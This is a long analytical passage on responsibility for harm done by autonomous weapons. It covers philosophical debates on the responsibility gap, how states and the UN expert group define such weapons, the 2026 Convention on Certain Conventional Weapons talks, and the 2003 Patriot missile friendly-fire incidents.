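Sparrow relies on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. By an autonomous agent he means one whose actions originate in it and serve its own ends. A fully autonomous agent has also, in some sense, chosen those ends. This sense of autonomy is close to personal autonomy. He recognises a weaker sense, in which a "fire and forget" missile is autonomous because it follows its target without immediate human control. He thinks such weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

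The principle seems too strong even for people. A gang leader who orders a murder is responsible for it along with the gunman, although the gunman could have refused. Sparrow concedes in a note that others can share responsibility by helping an agent or by creating the circumstances in which it acts, but he still thinks an agent's autonomy prevents us from attributing its actions to anyone else. If a human pilot had bombed the column, we would blame him, and we would also blame his commander if she had sent him out knowing he had killed prisoners before.

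*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the journal that published Sparrow's, contends that his argument rests on an incoherent assumption. Someone might think so because somebody is responsible whichever kind of autonomy the machine has. A machine with full personal autonomy could answer for the bombing itself, and if it has only operational autonomy, it has no ends of its own, so the people who built and used it seem responsible for what it does.

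Sparrow replies that some agents, such as child soldiers, fall between these two cases. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes decisions that her commander does not control, but she does not understand their moral meaning well enough to deserve punishment. He expects intelligent weapons to be in a similar position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers may hurt his case more than it helps. When child soldiers kill civilians, most people blame the adults who armed them, and the children's immaturity makes those adults more blameworthy. The adults did not control each shot, but they chose to give a child a rifle and send her into a village. The same reasoning applies to the aircraft. In another note, Sparrow says that the machine's "reasons" might just be the result of a calculation that weighs factors its programmers told it to consider, such as preserving its own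 side's forces and damaging enemy morale. If so, somebody chose those factors and failed to make the ban on killing prisoners override them.

### Unpredictability

Even if a machine has no reasons of its own, there may be nobody to hold responsible for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Matthias assumes only that the machine learns.

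Matthias starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and the operator takes responsibility for using it on those terms. If someone burns down his house with a candle, it is his own fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. This arrangement fails when a device changes its own rules during use, because the manufacturer can no longer specify what the device will do.

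One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars that learns which kinds of ground are easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience gained since landing. Programmers once wrote every instruction and could find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so people have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves. If it also learns by trial and error while in use, its makers cannot eliminate mistakes, because they are part of how it improves.

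Sparrow concludes that armies should not use weapons that create such gaps. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines, and wants a way to deal with the problem in moral practice and law.

But people can be responsible for harm that they could not predict in detail. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though they could not know which child it would bite. Statistics about a machine's overall performance also help in deciding who is responsible, because they bear on the decision to use the machine. A commander who knows that a weapon misreads one surrender in thirty can keep it away from places where soldiers are likely to surrender. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee against errors. An army could also stop the software from learning once testing was over, though it would still be unable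 to interpret the numbers the software had learned. Unpredictability is a better excuse when nobody could reasonably have discovered the danger, or when several people each knew only part of it.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal courts consider the accused's state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element of a crime, as well as what she did. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must normally prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. To convict someone of killing a soldier who had surrendered, they must also show that she was aware of the facts that gave him protection.

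Courts have disagreed about whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough for criminal responsibility. Under the usual reading of the Rome Statute, it is not. But in its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could satisfy the mental element of the crime of attacking civilians. It excluded negligence, where a person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed.

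Suppose an air force has a drone that is only operationally autonomous. It attacks groups of armed soldiers but breaks off if its software detects raised hands or a white flag. Three people contribute to what happens next:

- **The programmer** knows that the software often fails to recognise surrender when people are sitting down. He says so in a technical report and assumes that an operator will always watch the drone's video.
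- **The weapons reviewer** checks whether the law permits the new weapon, as Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires (the campaign group takes its name from this provision). He sees that the software passed its tests, overlooks the warning and approves the drone.
- **The commander** receives a short summary stating that the drone recognises surrender. She sends it to attack a column that is firing on her troops.

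While the drone is on its way, the soldiers stop fighting, stack their rifles and sit down by the road to wait to be captured, but the drone still bombs them.

The commander did not know that the soldiers had surrendered, and she believed that the drone would spare them if they did. The programmer knew about the drone's weakness but not about the attack, and the reviewer knew about neither. Nobody intended to kill surrendering soldiers or knew that the drone would do so. Even a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt would probably acquit all three. Only the programmer was aware of the risk, and he reported it and had some reason to think an operator would be watching. The reviewer was careless, but carelessness is not enough to convict someone of this war crime.

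Small changes to the facts would produce a different verdict. If the commander had seen the soldiers sit down and let the attack continue, she would have had the necessary knowledge. If the reviewer had hidden the warning to get the drone into service sooner, a court might find him reckless. The prosecution fails because three people each had part of the information and nobody combined it, not because the drone's autonomy by itself excuses anyone.

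This can also happen with ordinary weapons, as when an artillery crew shells a hospital because someone else drew the map wrong. Autonomous weapons make it more likely because there may be nobody to look at the target before the strike and notice the mistake. Some of these deaths are simply accidents. A responsibility gap exists only if someone ought to answer for the harm but it would be unfair to hold any particular person responsible. The drone case looks like a gap because the air force had the information it needed to prevent the bombing.

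### Existing and proposed ways to fill the gap

Courts can already convict commanders of crimes they did not order. Under the Rome Statute's rule on command responsibility, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. But the rule applies only if her forces commit a crime, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no intent or knowledge.

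Legislators could make it a separate offence to use an autonomous weapon without understanding it, but they would then have to decide how much a commander can be expected to understand. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) cite a list of what commanders should know, by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, but doubt that commanders could assess all of it in practice. The list includes the weapon's range and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether anyone could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well the army has trained its operators. Ignorance would become a weaker excuse after the drone had bombed one group of sitting soldiers, because commanders should then know that it might bomb another.

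A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever of its members was at fault. It must make reparation if they break the law of war, so the soldiers' families could be entitled to compensation without proof that a particular officer had a guilty mind. But Sparrow thinks the enemy is also owed a person who takes responsibility for the decision, and compensation from a government doesn't identify one. In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". Amoroso and Tamburrini quote this principle and point out that international agreement goes no further.

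Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person who takes up a prestigious office should agree in advance, as a condition of holding it, to answer for what a machine may do. This weakens Sparrow's complaint that blaming the commander is unfair, since the commander would have consented. It might also make officers more reluctant to use weapons they did not trust. But consenting to punishment does not make a person guilty. A court would not let a mother serve her son's prison sentence, even if she offered. Such an agreement is more convincing when it covers other burdens, such as meeting the families, explaining what happened and resigning.

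Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can have such duties even if they have made no agreement and done nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer because he caused the death and, like every driver, had a duty to guard against such accidents. The answer can be as brief as saying that he took care, failed for reasons beyond his control, and is sorry.

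Applied to artificial intelligence, Kiener's view implies that there are usually too many responsible people rather than too few. The programmer, the reviewer and the commander all contributed to the bombing and had a duty to guard against it, so all three would owe the soldiers' families an answer. This addresses Sparrow's worry that relatives would never learn why the soldiers died, but not his worry about punishment. Kiener separates the duty to answer from blame, and allows that a person can avoid blame by showing that she took proper care. A court might therefore be unable to convict any of the three.

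### Tracking and tracing

All these proposals settle who answers after a harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead want people to design weapons and armies so that the gap does not arise. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control to cover the machines through which people act, and they propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, according to which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. A system that gives the right answer by luck fails this test. For example, researchers trained software to tell wolves from huskies, and it seemed to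 do well until they discovered that it was relying on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To meet the condition, a weapon meant to spare children must detect them when they are there, report none when there are none, and continue to do so when other details of the scene change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will be perfect and that people must decide how reliable it has to be.

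The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. The term comes from cases such as that of a driver who hits someone when he is too drunk to control his car. His responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

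The drone that bombed the sitting soldiers fails both conditions. It fails tracking because the commander wanted to spare anyone who surrendered, and the drone could not recognise surrender in people who were sitting down. It fails tracing because no single person both understood what the drone could do and accepted responsibility for its use. The programmer knew its limits but thought its use was somebody else's responsibility, while the commander accepted that responsibility but overestimated what the drone could do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost exactly this combination and call it a responsibility gap. Their remedies include better training and clearer duties. They also say users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make this check possible.

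Sparrow's aircraft is harder to classify because he does not explain why it weighed its reasons as it did. If the commander wanted to take no prisoners and used the aircraft because it would kill soldiers who surrendered, it tracked her reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and do something terrible, and they would hold the commander culpable. If she wanted it to obey the law, it failed to track her reasons. The bombing could still be traced to her if she knew that the aircraft might make such a choice and that people would blame her for it. A responsibility gap exists only if no one person understood both of these things, and even then one can ask who let the air force use an aircraft that nobody understood.

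### Objections to the two conditions

Someone who wants a person to judge every attack will think these conditions are too weak. A machine that responded reliably to moral reasons would satisfy the tracking condition even if no person took part in the attack. The "human" in "human control" would then describe how the machine behaves, not who is in charge of it. The tracing condition does require a person, but she may have done her part years earlier in a laboratory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they do not think a controller has to be close to the outcome in time or space.

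It is also unclear how much the person must understand. The architect Eyal Weizman lost permission to travel to the United States after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat, and the official handling his case did not know why. Few systems built on neural networks will pass if tracing requires someone who can explain each output. Many more will pass if someone only has to know how often and in what conditions the system fails, but a commander may still not know why the drone chose one group of soldiers over another.

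The conditions also leave open what people should control. A programmer can control the data from which the software learns, a commander can control where and when to use the weapon, and a government can control whether the army has it at all. A junior engineer in the air force might understand the drone's weakness and feel responsible for what it did, but have none of these powers and be unable to stop the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing calls for people who can take active steps to prevent bad outcomes, but their formal statement of the condition mentions only understanding. They should add the power to act, because otherwise the engineer would satisfy the condition.

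Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that tracking is too strict a requirement. He imagines an office thermostat that learns to keep him comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, even though a colleague whom the cold could make ill is coming to a meeting. The thermostat does not respond to his moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says that he still controls it, and that the failure is his because he forgot about his colleague.

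Wood draws a similar conclusion about weapons that nobody can stop after launch. He thinks that if soldiers limit the targets and conditions of use beforehand, the weapon can extend their will instead of replacing it, and they remain responsible for the results. He assumes that armies and manufacturers are trying in good faith to obey the law.

Wood's argument works well for a commander who knows what the weapon will do within the limits she sets, but the commander in the drone example did not know this. She could have chosen the area and time carefully and still have sent the drone to bomb people who were trying to surrender, because the summary she read was wrong. If she had seen the programmer's warning, she could have used the drone only against targets such as unstaffed radar stations, where nobody's life would depend on whether it recognised surrender.

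## How states define an autonomous weapon, and what each definition covers

A rule on autonomous weapons applies only to weapons that count as autonomous, so a government that wants to keep a weapon can either oppose the rule or accept it and favour a definition that leaves the weapon out. No treaty yet settles which weapons count. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended their review conference by agreeing to work on a possible accord until 2028. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that they did not commit to binding rules. For now, states use their own definitions, which differ enough that a weapon can be autonomous under the US definition but not under China's.

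### Selecting and attacking

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it, so this is operational autonomy in the critical functions. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, because they can fire without further action from the operator.

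The directive separates these weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a ship is semi-autonomous if an operator selected that ship, however sophisticated the missile's guidance.

The department does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review most of them before development begins and again before soldiers receive them. Supervised systems that defend bases and vessels against sudden attack are exempt from review if they do not select people as targets. The directive does not cover mines.

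The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses almost the same definition. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Like the sensor-fused weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored target profile, so the user doesn't choose the specific target. The ICRC accepts that a mine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon under this definition.

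### Understanding a commander's intent

The British Ministry of Defence used a much more demanding definition. Its 2011 doctrine note, which Article 36 criticised, described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". The system would use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose a course of action that brought about the desired result. The ministry classed machines that follow programmed rules with predictable results as automated rather than autonomous. It kept its definition of autonomy in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft.

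This comes closer to personal autonomy because it concerns what a machine understands as well as what it does unaided. But it still falls short because the machine would be serving the commander's purpose rather than its own.

In *AI in the UK* (2018), a House of Lords committee criticised the UK government's definition of an autonomous weapon as out of step with those of most other governments. It warned that this difference prevented Britain from taking a full part in international debates. The committee recommended a definition closer to other countries', but the government declined to adopt one.

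The ministry's 2022 policy on artificial intelligence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This description no longer depends on whether the machine understands anything, but it includes a standard of control, so readers must decide how much human involvement the context requires before they can tell whether Britain opposes a given weapon. A second Lords committee asked for an operational definition in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), and the government again declined to adopt one.

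### China's five features

In a working paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

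Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks and a machine that nobody can stop endangers the side that launches it. A state could therefore sign a treaty banning only such weapons and go on developing nearly everything it had planned. China's 2022 paper distinguishes unacceptable autonomous weapons, which have these features, from acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

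### The definition agreed in Geneva

The parties to the convention asked a group of governmental experts to draft the elements of a possible instrument. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report's working definition covers any combination of weapons and other technology operating together that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator.

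The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. He said they had considered proposals to base it on a system's main function or the purpose of its design, but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition by describing a weapon as a surveillance drone with an extra feature.

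He also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. Planners of an attack choose a specific group when they identify a particular enemy formation themselves. If they instead set the weapon to search for tanks and it selects which ones to attack, they have named only a class, and the weapon still meets the definition. This is close to the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

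In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the definition may be broader than the group intended. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs to work. A missile battery can use data from a military weather station but can fire without it, so under that wording the station was not part of the weapon. The new wording requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third machine attack it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari points out that a state might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon, because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. The chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old.

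### Three weapons

These definitions diverge widely when applied to three weapons. A land mine explodes when someone steps on it. A missile-defence battery, set to automatic, detects incoming missiles and aircraft and fires at them while its crew watches and can stop it. A loitering munition is a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, like the one patrolling the road in the earlier example. The United States explicitly excludes mines, while the ICRC itself classes them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The other entries come from applying each definition's wording to the weapon.

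| Definition | Land mine | Missile-defence battery | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | No | Yes, though often exempt from senior review | Yes |
| Red Cross, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, 2011 and 2017 | No | No | No |
| China, 2018 | No: it does not learn | No: its crew can stop it | Only if it has all five features |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Unclear: a pressure plate may not "identify" anything | Yes, if it can hit crewed aircraft | Yes |

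The British definition excludes all three weapons because none of them understands what its commander wants. In its 2017 doctrine, the ministry stated that Britain had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. Under its definition, it could have bought a fleet of loitering munitions that chose their own targets without contradicting that statement. A prohibition based on such a demanding definition is easy to accept because it covers only machines that nobody has built.

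A broad definition can cover too much. Navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles since the 1980s, because a crew may have only seconds to react. A treaty banning every weapon that meets the ICRC's definition would ban these guns too, and sailors would die in attacks the guns could have stopped. States that rely on such defences would refuse to sign. The definition would also cover mines, which other treaties already govern, including a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

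A definition should identify which weapons are autonomous, and separate rules should determine which are acceptable. The ICRC uses a broad definition to identify the weapons that need attention, then proposes different rules for different weapons. A missile-defence battery can count as autonomous and still be acceptable because it defends a small area, fires mostly at objects rather than people, and has a crew watching it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal for graded control over weapons rests on similar reasoning.

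### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". American officials explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that no single level suits every weapon and situation, and that computers may perform some functions better than people. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand.

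Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over an area of ten square kilometres for two hours to destroy tanks. She has studied the area, knows that no civilians have been seen there since morning, and has read the test results. Her judgment may well be appropriate under the directive, although she won't know which vehicle the munition attacks until afterwards. Her control would probably not meet Article 36's requirements for meaningful human control, which include information about why a particular object has been identified as a target.

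The American standard therefore lets people exercise judgment earlier and over a larger set of possible attacks. It also has no minimum, because "appropriate" could mean approving every strike or only the mission. The Defense Department decides which, and outsiders have little basis for showing that it decided wrongly.

That flexibility has advantages. A rule that required human approval of each shot would make a missile-defence battery useless, and would change nothing for an operator who already approves every shot. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. These requirements limit the weapon's environment, but the commander decides how wide the limits are.

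### The Pentagon and the AI companies

In February 2026, the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) quarrelled with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over who may set such limits. The department wanted AI developers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He objected that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power them, but he did not call the weapons wrong in principle and allowed that they might prove critical to national defence. His objection is consequentialist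 and, unlike the argument from dignity, would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. He argued that a company should not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. The two sides nearly agreed about the weapons but still disagreed about the contract. The day after Amodei's statement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

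OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at the same time and published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under the contract, OpenAI's system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because the clause applies only where other rules already require that control, it may add little to existing policy by itself. Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, requires appropriate judgment but does not require a person to approve each attack. As further safeguards, OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, not on the weapons, and that the contract would hold the department to current policy even if that policy later changed.

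### Control clauses in the draft instrument

The expert group in Geneva tried to state more exactly what people must do. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement" and "appropriate", which are familiar from American policy, with "control", the word that campaigners and many governments wanted.

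The draft lists measures by which states should provide this control:

- People limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission, including by learning during use, unless a person intervenes.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
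- People use the weapon only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects, so as to reduce the danger to civilians.

These measures adjust a weapon's task, environment and means, and don't depend on any claim about what the machine understands. Under the draft, states would also have to make sure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. If the air force in the earlier example had done this, the programmer's warning would have reached the commander.

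The measures in the draft are recommendations, since it says what states "should" do. It also sets no numerical limits. A state could limit a weapon to an area of one square kilometre or a hundred, and claim in either case that the context made the limit appropriate.

The final text of September 2026 is weaker in several respects. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the text's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the group removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable and explainable. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States wanted more flexibility on human judgment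 in particular. Removing design matters because many of the decisions that determine what a weapon can recognise, including the programmer's, are made long before any commander sees it.

Türkiye accepted the report only on the understanding that its references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant, direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Its delegate added that even where the text contains the word "must", it only reflects obligations that each state already has. Other governments that take the same view can endorse every paragraph without changing how they use their weapons.

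### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating others

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and the December draft does both. It would bar states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would also bar them from using any autonomous weapon to attack civilians. Existing law already forbids most of this, but a treaty could still clarify how that law applies, particularly to software whose behaviour nobody can predict.

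The ICRC would go further than the draft. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reported that it wants a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. The ban on targeting people is the more radical demand because it would rule out a drone that targets enemy soldiers even if the drone made fewer mistakes than a human crew. The draft only recommends restricting autonomous weapons to military objects.

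At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that he saw no convincing reason for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and that they could reduce the harm war does to civilians. He agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its form, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also prefers national guidelines to a treaty. Both countries argue that existing law is sufficient, according to ThePrint.

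Austria's delegate said at the same meeting that the September text fell well below his country's expectations because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. He still considered it a good enough basis for negotiations. China welcomed the report and called for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not ask for a binding treaty. Britain also stressed preserving consensus.

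Support for a treaty grew quickly during 2026. Just over 40 states backed negotiations based on the draft at the start of the group's March session, and more than 70 did by the end of that week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September, 76 states did, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that negotiations begin.

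The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal even if a majority supported it. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

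States could also work through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In resolution 80/57, from its 2025 session, it asked the convention's parties to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees supported a further resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, but the states that vote for them could negotiate a treaty among themselves. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Supporters of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would have to decide whether strict rules without those countries would protect more people than weak rules that include them.

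## The Patriot missile battery that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

States accept autonomous weapons most readily when the weapons shoot down missiles and a crew can stop them. The US Army's Patriot is such a weapon, combining a radar, a computer and interceptor missiles. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it among the weapons that can select and attack targets without a person firing each shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, soldiers were watching the screens and had the authority to hold fire.

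### Two operating modes

When a Patriot's radar detects an object, the battery's computer follows it as a "track" and classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. Operators in a control station see the result as a symbol on a screen.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is only on the loop. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

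Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify something. The Army therefore told units not to use automatic mode when it introduced the Patriot in 1984. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles required steps too fast and complex for people to carry out. The Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode and kept relying on it. Hawley's main criticism is that once the mode is on, operators have few ways to influence how the computer conducts an attack.

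### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings.

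The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. The Tornado did not reply to an electronic request for identification. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, so they fired. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

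The British summary does not specify the battery's operating mode. It states that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they approved the shot, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The mode may have made little difference that night, because a crew that trusted the symbol would have approved the shot if asked and would not have stopped an automatic launch.

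### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. According to Hawley, units left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A battery could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to a US Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".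 The command centre then ordered two launches, and White was killed.

Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had created a track where there was no missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the officer had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched to its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

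The accounts differ on what the radars had detected and whether anyone meant to fire. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. Hawley's account, published fourteen years later, does explain the error. If he is right, a procedure meant to give people more control helped cause the launch, because it gave an order to get ready the effect of an order to fire.

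Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It also decided that nobody should face discipline over the F/A-18. Hawley reports that an Army board did recommend reprimanding the directing officer for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. He thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

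### Classification and identification

The British board listed eight factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss. Most of them were in place before the aircraft appeared on the crew's screen.

The first was the set of criteria the computer used to recognise an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available around the world. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

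Identification equipment also failed on the aircraft and was not fully set up at the battery. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which automatically answers a coded signal. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and many also used an encrypted one, Mode 4. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew did not know it had failed, so they could not follow the procedures for flying without it. The battery could send Mode 4 signals, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.

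The computer treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. But a friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't reply either, so how strongly silence suggests a missile depends partly on how many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during thirty days in which Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the Patriots had mistaken only one in 10,000 of these flights for a missile, they would have flagged about four friendly aircraft along with the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of their alarms would have been false.

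The board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board's members were puzzled that the armed forces had never found the resolve to fix it.

The crew might have caught the mistake with another source of information. But its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It described the crew as operating "autonomously", meaning without a direct link to headquarters. This differs from the computer's operational autonomy, but each made the other more dangerous because the crew had little except the computer's classification to rely on.

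Better communications would have solved only part of the problem. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots, radar aircraft and warships lacked the links needed to combine their information about a target. The planners who set the Tornado's route home also had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

### Training and automation bias

The British board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The crews had practised recognising general kinds of threat, but not spotting false alarms.

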